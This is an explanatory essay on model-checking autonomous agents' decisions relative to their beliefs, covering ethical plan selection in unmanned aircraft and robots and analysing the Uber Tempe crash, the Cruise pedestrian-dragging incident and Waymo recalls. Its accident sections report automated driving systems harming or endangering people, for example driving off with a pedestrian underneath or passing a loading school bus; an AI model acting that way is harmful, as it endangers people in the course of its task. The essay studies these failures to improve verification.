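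vGOAL, a language for specifying agents' decisions, avoids AJPF entirely. A translator works out all the states that a specification can reach and writes them as input for two established checkers: NuSMV, and Storm, which also handles probabilities. The test case was a warehouse where three mobile robots carry workpieces from two pick-up stations to one drop-off point. The checks covered safe battery levels, safe locations and whether the robots could finish their deliveries. With one delivery per robot, the smallest model had 1,799 states and took less than two minutes. With three deliveries each, the largest had 45,743 states and took more than seven hours. Nearly all of that time went on generating the states; NuSMV needed only about 24 minutes to check them. State explosion had returned, this time because of the number of goals.

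A shortcut reduces the seven hours to about 25 minutes. It checks each robot alone with its different types of delivery, then all three robots together with a single delivery each, in all eight combinations. These 11 small models have 24,355 states in total. An error in any of them proves that the full specification is faulty. Finding no errors is good evidence that the specification is correct, but not proof. The paper does not prove that a faulty specification always produces an error in one of the small models, and the shortcut does not cover three robots that are each partway through a list of deliveries.

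These figures are not directly comparable with the satellite times, partly because the vGOAL environment branches only on whether each action succeeds or fails in one of a few listed ways. The robots' beliefs change accordingly. The listed outcomes do not include a gripper reporting a successful pick-up when it has dropped the workpiece. In Dennis's terms, this environment is a structured abstraction, and proofs that use it cover fewer false beliefs than the satellite proofs do. *Model Checking of vGOAL* lists a direct comparison with AJPF as future work.

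Speed is no longer much of an obstacle when checking abstract models. *TraceFix* (2026) uses the checker TLC on models of how software agents coordinate, written in a notation for the specification language TLA+. The models ranged from 30 to 7.7 million states, and TLC finished each in under a minute, so it checked the largest at more than 120,000 states a second. AJPF checked three or four states a second on the satellite. The hardware was different, and a state of an abstract protocol is much simpler than a state of a running interpreter, but the gap shows roughly how much slower it is to check the code itself.

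Other researchers want to avoid exhaustive search. *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) argues that, when many agents interact, the number of cases can make model checking as impractical as thorough testing. It proposes using proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof a person constructs. Such a proof can cover all cases with one general argument, but someone has to find that argument.

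In *Composable Verification Pipelines for Multi-Agent Systems*, Mendez and Brännström (2026) check a recorded sequence of states and actions against a set of rules. The method's running time grows only in proportion to the length of the sequence and the number of rules. It is fast because it examines only the sequences it is given. It could find a violation in a satellite's log, but it would not have found the thruster that broke twice unless the log already contained that event.

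AJPF is still used for Gwendolen agents, with the same property language. The inspection robot had to stop immediately, but AJPF cannot express that requirement, so Benjumea and colleagues checked only that the agent eventually believes it has stopped. They acknowledge this weakness and suggest extracting the agent's code to check its timing separately. They report no state counts or times, but with one plan and a couple of percepts, the search must have been tiny.

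## What does an ethical guarantee of this kind say?

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, applied the same method to an unmanned aircraft that must choose a plan when every option may do some harm. They proved that its agent chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs", where "most ethical" means best according to a ranking of harms that people wrote into the program.

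### How the aircraft chooses

Most of the time the agent follows plans that programmers wrote in advance and checked against the Rules of the Air. It reasons about ethics only when no plan applies, or when a plan it has tried doesn't seem to be working. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, a 2013 conference paper by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes an earlier version of the system, written in Ethan, an extension of Gwendolen. The agent sends a separate planner its current goal and a list of the ethical principles that matter in the situation. The planner returns new plans, each annotated with the principles it might breach. The agent then compares these annotations using its own ranking, which it doesn't share with the planner, and selects the plan with the least serious breaches.

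*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) restates the definitions from the 2016 study. An ethical principle Eφ means that the agent considers it unethical to cause ¬φ or allow it to happen. An ethical policy is a pair ⟨𝔼, ≥⟩, where 𝔼 is a finite set of principles and ≥ ranks all of them, with ties allowed. The aircraft's policy has four principles, and the worst breach is harming people, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property.

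Principles this general don't specify what a planner should avoid. Moving ten metres to the left might injure somebody while the aircraft is on the ground, but is probably harmless in the air. The 2013 version therefore uses entries of the form E(c, φ, i), which means that outcome φ breaches a principle in context c, with seriousness i. Each phase of flight, such as taxiing or landing, is a context.

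The agent compares two plans by the most serious breach in each. If these are equally serious, it moves down the ranks until it finds a difference, and prefers the plan with fewer breaches at that rank. Plans with the same number of breaches at every rank count as equally ethical. In one of the 2013 scenarios, an aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe landing site, so the planner offers three unsafe ones.

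| Landing site | Principles at risk, with their seriousness |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), the rule against flying below 500 feet (2), the aircraft itself (1) |
| Field with people in it | people (5), the 500-feet rule (2) |
| Empty public road | critical infrastructure (4), the 500-feet rule (2) |

The agent chooses the road. It rules out the crowded field because hitting people is the most serious breach in the table. The road and the power lines tie at 4, and the power lines lose because of the 3. The agent doesn't add the numbers up, so if the road were closed, it would choose the power lines, which total 10, over the crowded field, which totals 7. It also ignores how badly a plan breaches a principle, so a field with one person in it and a field with fifty would get the same mark.

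Some earlier systems used ethics only as a veto. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, built by Arkin and colleagues, which blocked a proposed attack if it violated a prohibition or left an obligation unfulfilled. A veto doesn't help an aircraft that is running out of fuel, because it will come down somewhere even if every landing site is vetoed. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) similarly contrasts systems that class each choice as ethical or unethical with a verified BDI system that picks the least bad option when all are unethical.

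### What AJPF proved about the aircraft

AJPF's property language has no operator for ethics. In 2013, Dennis and colleagues worked around this by having the agent store extra beliefs about which plans apply, which ones it has tried, which principles each plan may breach, and which principles the selected plan may breach. From these the agent derives another belief, others_violate(L), which is true when every untried plan breaches at least one principle in the list L. They considered this a stopgap because beliefs that exist only for verification could affect how the program runs.

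They checked a scenario in which another aircraft approaches head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, but the agent has already turned right and its sensor still reports the intruder. The planner offers three plans. Turning left breaks the right-turn rule. Returning to base risks a collision with an aircraft. An emergency landing also risks that, along with a collision with objects on the ground and a breach of the 500-feet rule. If φ₄ stands for "do not collide with aircraft", the most serious principle here, one of the verified properties is

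□(B concern(φ₄) ⇒ B others_violate([φ₄])).

Whenever the agent believes that its selected plan risks a collision with an aircraft, it also believes that every plan it hasn't tried carries the same risk. The properties for less serious principles are similar but list more risks. For example, the agent may select a plan that risks hitting objects on the ground only if every untried plan risks that or a collision with an aircraft. In the AJPF runs, the intruder could appear or disappear at any point, so each plan could succeed or fail. AJPF explored 54 states and took between 21 and 25 seconds for each property.

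These four properties do not quite establish that the agent always picks the most ethical plan. A faulty agent might try the emergency landing before returning to base, which is the wrong order because both plans risk a collision with an aircraft and the landing also breaches two other principles. All four properties would still hold, because the remaining plan, returning to base, also breaches φ₄. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of the same type can establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical plan.

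Dennis's 2023 slides, *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, describe a broader check of how the aircraft agent chooses a plan. The check used anonymous plans, which were only labels with no particular route or landing site. AJPF annotated these plans with every combination of breached principles and confirmed that the agent always selected the least unethical plan. The result therefore also holds when the annotations are false, for the same reason that the cruise control's result holds when its percepts are false.

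The ranking can also be wrong. In another of the 2013 scenarios, an aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue into a manned aircraft crossing ahead. The text ranks a collision with the manned aircraft as the most serious breach, but the printed program numbers the four principles in the opposite order. Under the paper's own definition, an agent with those numbers would continue into the manned aircraft. This is probably a slip in the printed listing, since Dennis and colleagues report that the agent turned left. Checking a property like the one above would catch such a mistake in a real program, as long as the engineer writes the list of principles separately from the program. If the engineer copied the order from the program, the check would pass despite the mistake.

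### Three beliefs behind each choice

The agent's choice rests on three kinds of belief: what the situation is (for instance, whether a field is empty), what each plan will lead to, and which principle, if any, that outcome breaches. In Ethan, the planner works out the outcomes and the breaches but returns only the breaches, so the agent can't check how the planner arrived at them. The 2013 prototype didn't test whether a planner gets them right either, because its planners were stand-ins with answers written in advance for each scenario. Dennis and Fisher observe that case studies in machine ethics tend to gather evidence by very simple methods, or supply it in the required form, and concentrate on the reasoning that follows.

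A hypothetical emergency landing shows what happens when each kind of belief is false. An aircraft is low on fuel and can reach two sites, a field and a rocky slope. Landing on the slope will wreck the aircraft but hurt nobody, and the planner always correctly annotates that option with "damage to the aircraft". The policy comes from the 2016 study and ranks harming people as the worst breach and damaging property as the least serious.

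| False belief | What is actually the case | Breaches the planner lists for the field | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the situation is | Walkers are crossing the field, but the camera has missed them | none | The aircraft lands in the field and hits them |
| What the plan will lead to | The planner knows there are walkers at the far end and predicts that the aircraft will stop well short of them, but the grass is wet | none | The aircraft slides into them |
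| Which principle the plan breaches | The planner knows that the aircraft will bring down a power line and cut off a hospital, but it classes a power cut only as damage to property | damage to property | Patients on ventilators die |

The agent chooses the field every time, because a plan with no listed breaches, or with only damage to property, ranks above one that wrecks the aircraft. If the annotations had been true, the same program would have chosen the slope.

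The verified property for the worst breach is that if the agent believes its selected plan risks harming people, it believes every other plan does too. This property holds in all three runs because the agent never believes that landing in the field risks harming people. With the power line, the agent believes that its plan risks damaging property, so the corresponding verified property for that principle requires the slope to have a breach at least as serious. The slope has one, damage to the aircraft, so this property holds too. Without the belief operators, the property for harming people fails in every run, since landing in the field harms people and landing on the slope would not.

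The problem is worse when the planner has no information about a site. Under the closed-world assumption, Ethan treats a plan as breaching a principle only if the agent can derive that it does. A planner with no information about the field would therefore return the same empty list of breached principles as one that had surveyed it and found it safe. The agent would then prefer the unknown field to a slope whose dangers the planner had listed. An engineer could prevent this by requiring the planner to list every principle whose breach it can't rule out.

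The planner may also miss a plan. If it overlooks an empty airstrip behind the next hill, the agent can still satisfy every property by choosing the best of the remaining plans. If the agent had a false belief about the phase of flight, it would apply the ranking for the wrong context, so it could make a bad choice even with correct annotations.

AJPF's check of the head-on scenario already included cases like these. Suppose the right turn has succeeded but the sensor keeps reporting an intruder. The agent concludes that the turn has failed and turns left, against the Rules of the Air. If the false report continues, it heads back to base, which it believes risks a collision with another aircraft. Every property holds throughout, although the aircraft had no reason to turn left or head back.

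### Robots that simulate the outcomes

Some robots predict outcomes themselves. Alan Winfield and colleagues built a small robot with a "consequence engine", which simulates each available action, scores the results for the robot and any people nearby, and uses the scores to choose an action. They tested it near a hole in the ground, with other small robots playing the humans. The robot could save a human heading for the hole by moving into the human's path, which made the human turn aside to avoid a collision. It always succeeded with one human, but with two it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

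Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, wrote a version of this engine that AJPF can check. It keeps the actions with the least serious predicted outcomes for humans, and from those it keeps the ones that are best for the robot. They checked the engine without a robot or a simulator. The verification environment offered four unnamed actions and randomly assigned each any combination of four predicted outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision, or the robot in a collision. That gives 16 combinations for each action and 65,536 for all four. They proved that if the engine selects an action with the predicted outcome "human in the hole", every other action has that predicted outcome too. Because the predictions were assigned at random, the proof covers how the engine chooses among them, not their accuracy.

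An engine that made this choice correctly could still let somebody fall into a hole, even in a simulated world with no faulty sensors. Dennis and colleagues put the robot and two humans in a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. Each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step. The first human never fell in, but the second did with a probability of about 72%. The engine looks only one action ahead. At the start nobody was in danger, so the robot moved to the far corner, the safe point nearest its goal. When the second human came close to the hole, the hole was between them and the robot. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the engine can't recognise an action that leads to a situation where every further action is unethical. In this world they could prove only that, if the robot believes that a particular human is in danger and believes it has a safe path to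 them, it never comes to believe that they have fallen in.

Bremner and others later built a more elaborate version with two humanoid NAO robots, one playing the human. *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* reports that its simulator assumes people walk in a straight line to some object in the room, don't know which objects are dangerous, and stop when they come within half a metre of the robot. A BDI agent then compares the predicted results of the possible tasks using Asimov's three laws, which put human safety first, then obedience, then the robot's own survival. Bremner and colleagues chose the laws because they are simple and well known, but do not endorse them as a real code of ethics.

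In the AJPF check of this agent that Dennis and Fisher describe, the environment offered two or three tasks and, for each pair and each law, specified which task was better or that they were equal. AJPF tried all the possibilities and confirmed, for example, that the agent selects a task that breaks the third law only if every alternative breaks the first or second. This result would still hold if a real person changed direction halfway across the room and made the simulator's prediction false. The robot repeats its predictions about once a second, so it might correct the mistake in time, but the proof does not cover that.

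This robot's programmers also had to decide what counts as a breach. The robot treats all distances from danger above a threshold as equally good, so it does not always try to keep people as far away as possible. In the experiments, a robot counted as having met danger when it was within one metre of the dangerous object, and Bremner and colleagues set the threshold at 1.5 metres to allow for errors in the simulation. If two tasks would leave the person 1.6 metres and 3 metres from the object, the agent treats them as equally safe for the person and chooses between them on other grounds. Bremner and colleagues rightly point out that the threshold is part of the robot's ethics and that anyone can inspect it.

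### Properties of the reasoning and properties of the rules

Many ethical dilemmas have no agreed right answer, so engineers cannot simply verify that the system always does the right thing. Dennis and Fisher therefore distinguish two kinds of property that engineers can state. The first is that the program implements its ethical theory correctly, which usually means that it always picks the option the theory ranks as least bad. The properties for the aircraft's selection among anonymous plans and the consequence engine's choice among random predictions are both of this kind.

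The second kind concerns whether the rules themselves are right, and engineers check it on specific scenarios where people agree about the answer. For the 2016 aircraft, the scenario was an emergency landing with four possible sites: a field with power lines, a field with people in it, a public road and an empty field. AJPF varied which sites were available and confirmed, among other things, that the aircraft landed on the road only when there was no empty field. A check like this could expose the mistake about the hospital's power supply if somebody thought to include a hospital. It wouldn't expose the unseen walkers or the wet grass, because the consequences of each landing were fixed in advance.

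A system can have one kind of property without the other. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that they programmed with the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. One of its conditions is that a bad consequence must not be the means of achieving a good one. The home could turn on the lights and tell people to evacuate. Having the lights on had a value of −1, because it uses electricity, and people being safe had a value of 10. When a fire broke out in the dark, the designers expected the home to turn on the lights and evacuate everyone. But people could see to leave only if the lights were on. Having the lights on was therefore a bad consequence that served as a means to everyone's safety, which the principle forbids, so the home did not evacuate anyone.

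The home had applied the principle as its designers had formalised it, so a check of the first kind would have passed. The designers found the problem when they tried to verify a property of the second kind, that the home always evacuates in a fire. Each rule in the program looked reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher argue that many people would have approved them without noticing the consequence. They therefore argue that a system still needs verification after the people it affects have signed off its values. When they first published the system in 2021, they and their co-authors could not agree on how to fix the problem. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further effect of the lights being on, so it no longer counts as a means of saving anybody.

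People can only approve a property they understand. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest translating verified properties from logic into ordinary language so that people without formal training can check them against what the system is supposed to do. Their example is that the agent will eventually believe it has reached the goal location. Leaving out "believe" would turn this into a promise about where the robot will be. The aircraft's guarantee is easier to mistranslate, because "the aircraft always takes the most ethical option" sounds complete. An accurate translation is that, among the plans its planner offers and it has not yet tried, the aircraft takes the one whose listed breaches are least serious under the ranking its designers chose.

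## How do beliefs and commands come apart from the world?

The cruise control that Dennis and colleagues verified accelerates only when it believes that the distance to the vehicle ahead is safe. A radar measures that distance, other software works out whether it is long enough at the current speed, and the abstraction engine gives the agent the percept "safe". After the agent sends the command to accelerate, the car's engine and wheels must carry it out. AJPF's proof covers only what the agent does between receiving the percept and sending the command, so the proof still holds if a fault occurs at any other step.

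### From the world to a belief

The sensor itself can be wrong. Ford recalled some 2023 Escapes because their radar modules had left the factory misaligned. According to the recall notice in Justia's *Ford Escape 2023*, a misaligned radar can make the cruise control mistake an overhead object for one in the car's path, so the car slows or stops unexpectedly. A verified agent in that car would lose the belief "safe" and brake, as its program requires, and the driver behind might run into it.

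Software can also misinterpret an accurate picture. Suppose the search robot's camera photographs a coat on the rubble and the image classifier labels it a person. The robot stops searching, although the survivor is two squares away. The verified property still holds because the robot believes it has found somebody.

Thresholds discard information by design. The inspection robot's agent learns of an obstacle only when it is within five centimetres. If the robot passes somebody's foot at six centimetres, the agent receives nothing, and an engineer who later read its beliefs would find no trace of the near miss.

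Sometimes an agent has no belief that represents something important to its decision. The taxi agent of Fernandes and colleagues chooses the least damaging obstacle to hit, and their check distinguished obstacles only by the damage to the taxi. A pedestrian would damage a taxi less than a wall would, so an agent with only those beliefs would steer for the pedestrian. Its beliefs would all be true, and it would still satisfy the property that it chooses the least damaging obstacle.

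A true belief can also become false after the agent acquires it. The search robot marks a square as empty after looking at it and does not go back. If a survivor then crawls into that square, the robot still believes it is empty and may conclude that the whole area is empty.

Finally, a program can treat a missing belief as false. The verified aircraft turns left near an aerodrome by default. If a controller orders a right turn by radio and the message never arrives, the aircraft turns left, perhaps into the traffic the controller wanted it to avoid.

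### From a command to its effect

AJPF's operator A, for actions, depends on the commands the program executes, not on their physical effects. During checking, "A brake" becomes true when the agent executes the brake command in the verification environment, which has no brakes. On an icy road, the program can send the same command and the car can still slide on. Any property of the form "if the agent believes the distance is unsafe, it eventually brakes" still holds, because the agent sent the command.

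A failed command can also produce a false belief, because some programs record that a command succeeded without checking. The inspection robot's agent does this when it stops the robot, so if the robot is on a slope and its brakes are weak, it keeps rolling while the agent believes it is stationary. Some systems check the effect of a command with a separate sensor measurement, but that sensor can fail in the ways already described.

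Two road accidents show how several of these failures can combine. Investigators published enough about the cars' decision rules to ask which belief-relative properties those rules would have satisfied, although neither car ran a verified BDI agent and nobody had model-checked either car's decisions in the way described here.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at a place with no crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed what the software had represented at each moment. The table shortens the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System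 and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Class of object | Predicted movement | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none; not in the car's path | drove on |
| 5.2 | unknown object | standing still, not in the car's path | drove on |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still, not in the car's path | drove on |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane | drove on |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternately vehicle and unknown object | alternately along the next lane and standing still | drove on |
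| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still, not in the car's path | drove on |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane | drove on |
| 1.5 | unknown object | standing still, partly in the car's lane | planned to steer round it |
| 1.2 | bicycle | along the car's own lane | held back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | bicycle | along the car's own lane | sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

The software reported no sensor failure, and it tracked something at the pedestrian's position from 5.6 seconds before impact until the collision. But each time it changed the object's class, it ignored where the object had been, so it could not tell that the object was moving and usually predicted that it would stay still. When the class stayed the same for long enough, the software assigned the object a goal typical of that class, such as following the lane for a vehicle or bicycle. Neither prediction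 fitted a person walking steadily across the road. The software never classed her as a pedestrian because, according to the NTSB, its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes.

Until 1.2 seconds before impact, the car's choices were appropriate to what its software represented. A car need not brake for a bicycle travelling along the next lane, and when the object seemed to be partly in the car's own lane, the software planned a path around it. Until those last 1.2 seconds, the car would have met a requirement to avoid every object it believed to be in its path. Over the whole journey, it would also have trivially met a requirement to brake for every pedestrian it believed to be in its path, because it never believed there was one.

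In the last 1.2 seconds, the software still misclassified the object, but it had correctly detected that something was in the car's lane and that a collision was imminent. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than a set rate. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. If the permitted braking could still prevent the collision afterwards, the software would apply it. If not, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to reduce the severity of an impact.

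The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at 7 metres per second squared from the start of the emergency would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph, though the true figure would have been higher because brakes take time to build up. Uber's system also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while it was driving the car. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

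Uber's emergency rule could pass or fail a belief-relative check, depending on the property. The rule satisfies "if an emergency persists, the car eventually plans to slow down". Without deadlines, AJPF could not distinguish a plan made at once from one made a second later, when only 0.2 seconds remained. The rule violates "if the car believes a collision is imminent, it brakes as hard as it can", even when the car's beliefs are true. Engineers could have found this failure by reading the rule, without knowing how the software classified a woman with a bicycle.

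Uber introduced the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for hazards that did not exist. Waiting before acting on an unreliable belief may be sensible, but AJPF's belief operator B has no degrees of confidence. In a proof, "collision imminent" is the same belief whether it is right nine times out of ten or once in ten.

Uber's rule also relied on the operator to act during that second. She had been looking down toward where she had put her phone for about five of the last six seconds. NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. A proof that either the car or the operator would brake in time would have needed the explicit assumption that she was watching the road.

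The software planned its gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. Because of a small communication delay, the NTSB could not determine whether the slowdown had begun by then.

### San Francisco, October 2023

Uber's software failed to predict a collision, whereas the software in a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, misjudged one that had already happened. Cruise commissioned a report on the accident from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis from the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges their timelines.

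On 2 October 2023, a woman crossing against the signal stopped in the lane beside an empty Cruise taxi, and a human-driven Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph. About two seconds before the impact, the taxi's software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them, but it did not account for that possibility. In BDI terms, it had beliefs about where each was going but no rule for combining those beliefs.

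The impact sent her into the taxi's lane. According to Koopman, the taxi could have avoided her completely by braking as soon as she entered the lane, 0.78 seconds before it hit her, but at that moment it was still gaining speed slightly. It struck her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it set off again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

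According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the software responded to a collision by either pulling the taxi over out of traffic or keeping it where it was, depending on factors such as who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It took this collision for a side impact and pulled over. Exponent's explanation, quoted in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn’t Think Its Robotaxi Dragging A Pedestrian Was* (2024), is that just before impact the laser sensors detected little of the pedestrian except a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her at the side of the taxi when she was in front of it. Cruise later reported that a map error contributed, because the software did not recognise that the taxi was already in the outermost lane.

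A single subsystem both interpreted the collision and chose the response, so there was no separate decision program for a tool like AJPF to check. The rule can still be checked by hand. If the requirement is that the taxi pulls over only after a collision it believes to be lateral, the rule meets it, and the software followed the rule here. Cruise updated the collision subsystem and reported that, with the update, the taxi would have remained stationary, which also fits an error of belief.

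It is less certain whether the rule meets a stricter requirement, that the taxi must not move after a collision it believes involved a pedestrian. Cruise wrote that the taxi had determined the collision to be "a side impact with the pedestrian". If the software did represent the other party as a pedestrian, the rule would fail this requirement even if she really had been at the side, because it allowed the taxi to drive off. However, Koopman describes software that had all but lost track of her. It last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before impact, and it braked because something undefined occupied the road. If the software no longer represented her as a pedestrian when it chose its response, the rule would meet the requirement on this occasion only because that belief was missing.

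The requirement could instead be that after a collision the taxi moves only if it believes that nobody is underneath it or in its way. A taxi that had lost track of the pedestrian would then have stayed still unless its software had also wrongly concluded that the road was clear. The cruise control example involves the same choice, between requiring the belief "safe" and requiring the absence of the belief "too close". However, a taxi that stops in traffic after every minor bump can cause further collisions and block the road, which is why Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over. Koopman would have required at least approval from Cruise's remote assistance staff before the taxi moved again, but they connected to it when it was already pulling over.

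The taxi eventually stopped because of another false belief. The manoeuvre could have covered as much as 100 feet, but one of the wheels was spinning against the woman's leg. Koopman puts the wheel's speed at perhaps 20 mph, far faster than the taxi was moving, so the command to drive was not having its intended effect. The software attributed the difference in wheel speeds to a failed speed sensor and stopped the car, which probably spared her worse injuries. A belief-relative check would count this as a correct response to a broken sensor, although no sensor had broken.

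Exponent found no hardware or software failure behind the accident. Cruise estimated that, with the original software, a collision that risked serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, which makes the fault hard to find by road testing. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, after the recall, by which time Cruise had ceased operations (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

### Errors of belief and errors of decision

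An error of belief is a choice that would be right if the system's beliefs were true, while an error of decision is a choice that is wrong even given those beliefs. One way to distinguish them is to imagine running the same program with true beliefs. If it then chooses well, false beliefs were at least part of the cause. If the original choice was also wrong given the program's beliefs, there was an error of decision, which a model checker could have found with a suitable property.

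One recent case from Waymo, another driverless-taxi company, is a fairly clear error of belief. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. A rule that the car may drive past a school bus only if it believes the signals are off would pass any belief-relative check, and the car appears to have followed such a rule. The false belief came from a person, so better sensors alone would not have prevented it. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was stopped, and nobody was hit.

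A decision error occurred three months later, on 20 April. Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that one of its cars came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected that the water might be impassable, and drove on at reduced speed. The belief was correct, as the water was impassable. The car would have failed a check that it never enters a lane it believes may be impassable. As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted when and where its cars drive if there is a higher risk of floods on faster roads. This makes such encounters rarer but does not change what a car does in them. Waymo was still working on a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

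The line is less clear in an earlier school-bus fault, which Waymo described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had one rule for stopping when a school bus showed its signals and another for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. From September 2025, some cars correctly stopped for a bus, then determined that they might be impeding it or another priority vehicle and drove on while the signals were still active. Police issued 12 citations, and there were no collisions.

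The rule about priority vehicles already existed, but the fault appeared only after a software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. The new predictions led the cars to conclude that they were in the way. The cause therefore looks like an error of belief, since a bus that is loading children is not trying to go anywhere. But the ordering of the two rules was also wrong, because a car should not drive past a school bus's stop arm even if it really is impeding the bus. Better predictions or a better ordering would have kept the cars still, and Waymo changed the ordering.

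Dennis's robot with one plan to stop and another to follow the path had the same structure. A model checker given the beliefs "the bus is showing its signals" and "I am in its way" would have tried both together and found that the car drives off. It would have found this in the older software too, before the new predictions made the combination common. With a structured abstraction that ruled out impeding a stationary bus, the checker would have missed the fault.

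Where engineers draw the boundary of the program also affects which mistakes verification can find. If a separate component supplies "I am in its way" as a percept, the proof does not cover a mistaken prediction. If the agent instead infers this from simpler percepts, such as the positions of the vehicles and the state of the lights, the reasoning is part of the program, and the same mistake is a programming fault that AJPF could find.

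Sometimes even the company does not identify the cause. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in July, Waymo says its cars drove into freeway construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. In Phoenix in April, cars drove past ramp closure signs they did not recognise. In the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction, and Waymo gives both explanations without choosing between them. The cars made an error of belief if they did not recognise the zone, and an error of decision if they saw the cones but judged another hazard to be worse. Waymo's update improved the recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority over other hazards, so the remedy does not show which error the seven cars made.

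## Can a proof about beliefs be extended to the world?

A proof about an agent's decisions relative to its beliefs still holds when those beliefs are false, so the proof alone can't show what will happen on the road. Engineers can show this if they add premises that connect the agent's beliefs and commands to the world. This is a form of assume-guarantee reasoning, in which they prove what a component does assuming its surroundings behave in a stated way, and justify that assumption separately.

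Dennis and colleagues extend a proof about beliefs to the world in three steps. First, the AJPF model checker proves a property φ of the agent relative to its beliefs. Second, the engineer writes down an assumption ψ about the sensors, motors or surroundings. Third, if φ and ψ together imply a world property ξ, then ξ holds wherever ψ is true. Only the first step needs a model checker. The last is ordinary logic and takes little computation because it no longer involves the program.

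### A search of nine squares

Their worked example is the search robot on a three-by-three grid, with one person somewhere under the rubble. AJPF verified this property:

□¬B human ⇒ (◇B at(0,0) ∧ ◇B at(0,1) ∧ … ∧ ◇B at(2,2)).

If the robot never believes that it sees a human, then for each of the nine squares it eventually believes that it is there. At one point Dennis and colleagues print the formula with □ ("always") in front of the whole implication. That version would require the robot to visit all nine squares after any moment at which it sees nobody, so a robot that finds somebody in the fourth square and stops there violates it. The argument needs the version they gave to a theorem prover, in which □ covers only "the robot does not believe that it sees a human".

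They add three environmental assumptions:

- **correct_sensors:** at every moment, the robot believes that it sees a human if and only if the two are in the same square.
- **correct_movement:** at every moment and for every square, the robot believes that it is in the square if and only if it is there.
- **A stationary human:** there is a square on the grid in which the human always is.

The conclusion is ◇found_human, where found_human means that the robot and the human are in the same square and the robot believes it sees the human. In the derivation, *h* is the human's square. Either the robot believes at some moment that it sees a human, or it never does.

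1. Suppose that at some moment it does. By correct_sensors, it is then in the human's square, so found_human holds.
2. Suppose that it never does. By the verified property, it eventually believes that it is at *h*.
3. By correct_movement, it is then really at *h*.
4. The human is at *h* too, because the human never moves.
5. By correct_sensors, the robot believes that it sees a human. This contradicts the supposition in step 2, so that case cannot arise.

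Only step 2 uses anything that AJPF proved. Dennis and colleagues also confirmed the theorem with an automatic prover, the Logics Workbench. They gave it 28 separate symbols: one for the robot's belief that it sees a human, and nine each for the robot's believed position, its actual position, and the human's position. Only the premises connect the symbol for "the robot believes it is at (0,0)" to the symbol for "the robot is at (0,0)".

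### What each premise contributes

Without any one of the premises, the robot can fail while the verified property and the other premises still hold.

| Premise dropped | What can then happen | Step that fails |
|---|---|---|
| correct_sensors (the camera can miss people) | The robot stands in the survivor's square, sees nobody and later concludes that the area is empty | 5 |
| correct_sensors (the camera can raise false alarms) | The robot takes a coat for a person in the second square and stops searching | 1 |
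| correct_movement | The wheels jam in the first square; the robot records nine arrivals, sees nobody and concludes that the area is empty | 3 |
| Stationary human | The survivor crawls from an unsearched square into one that the robot has already searched | 4 |

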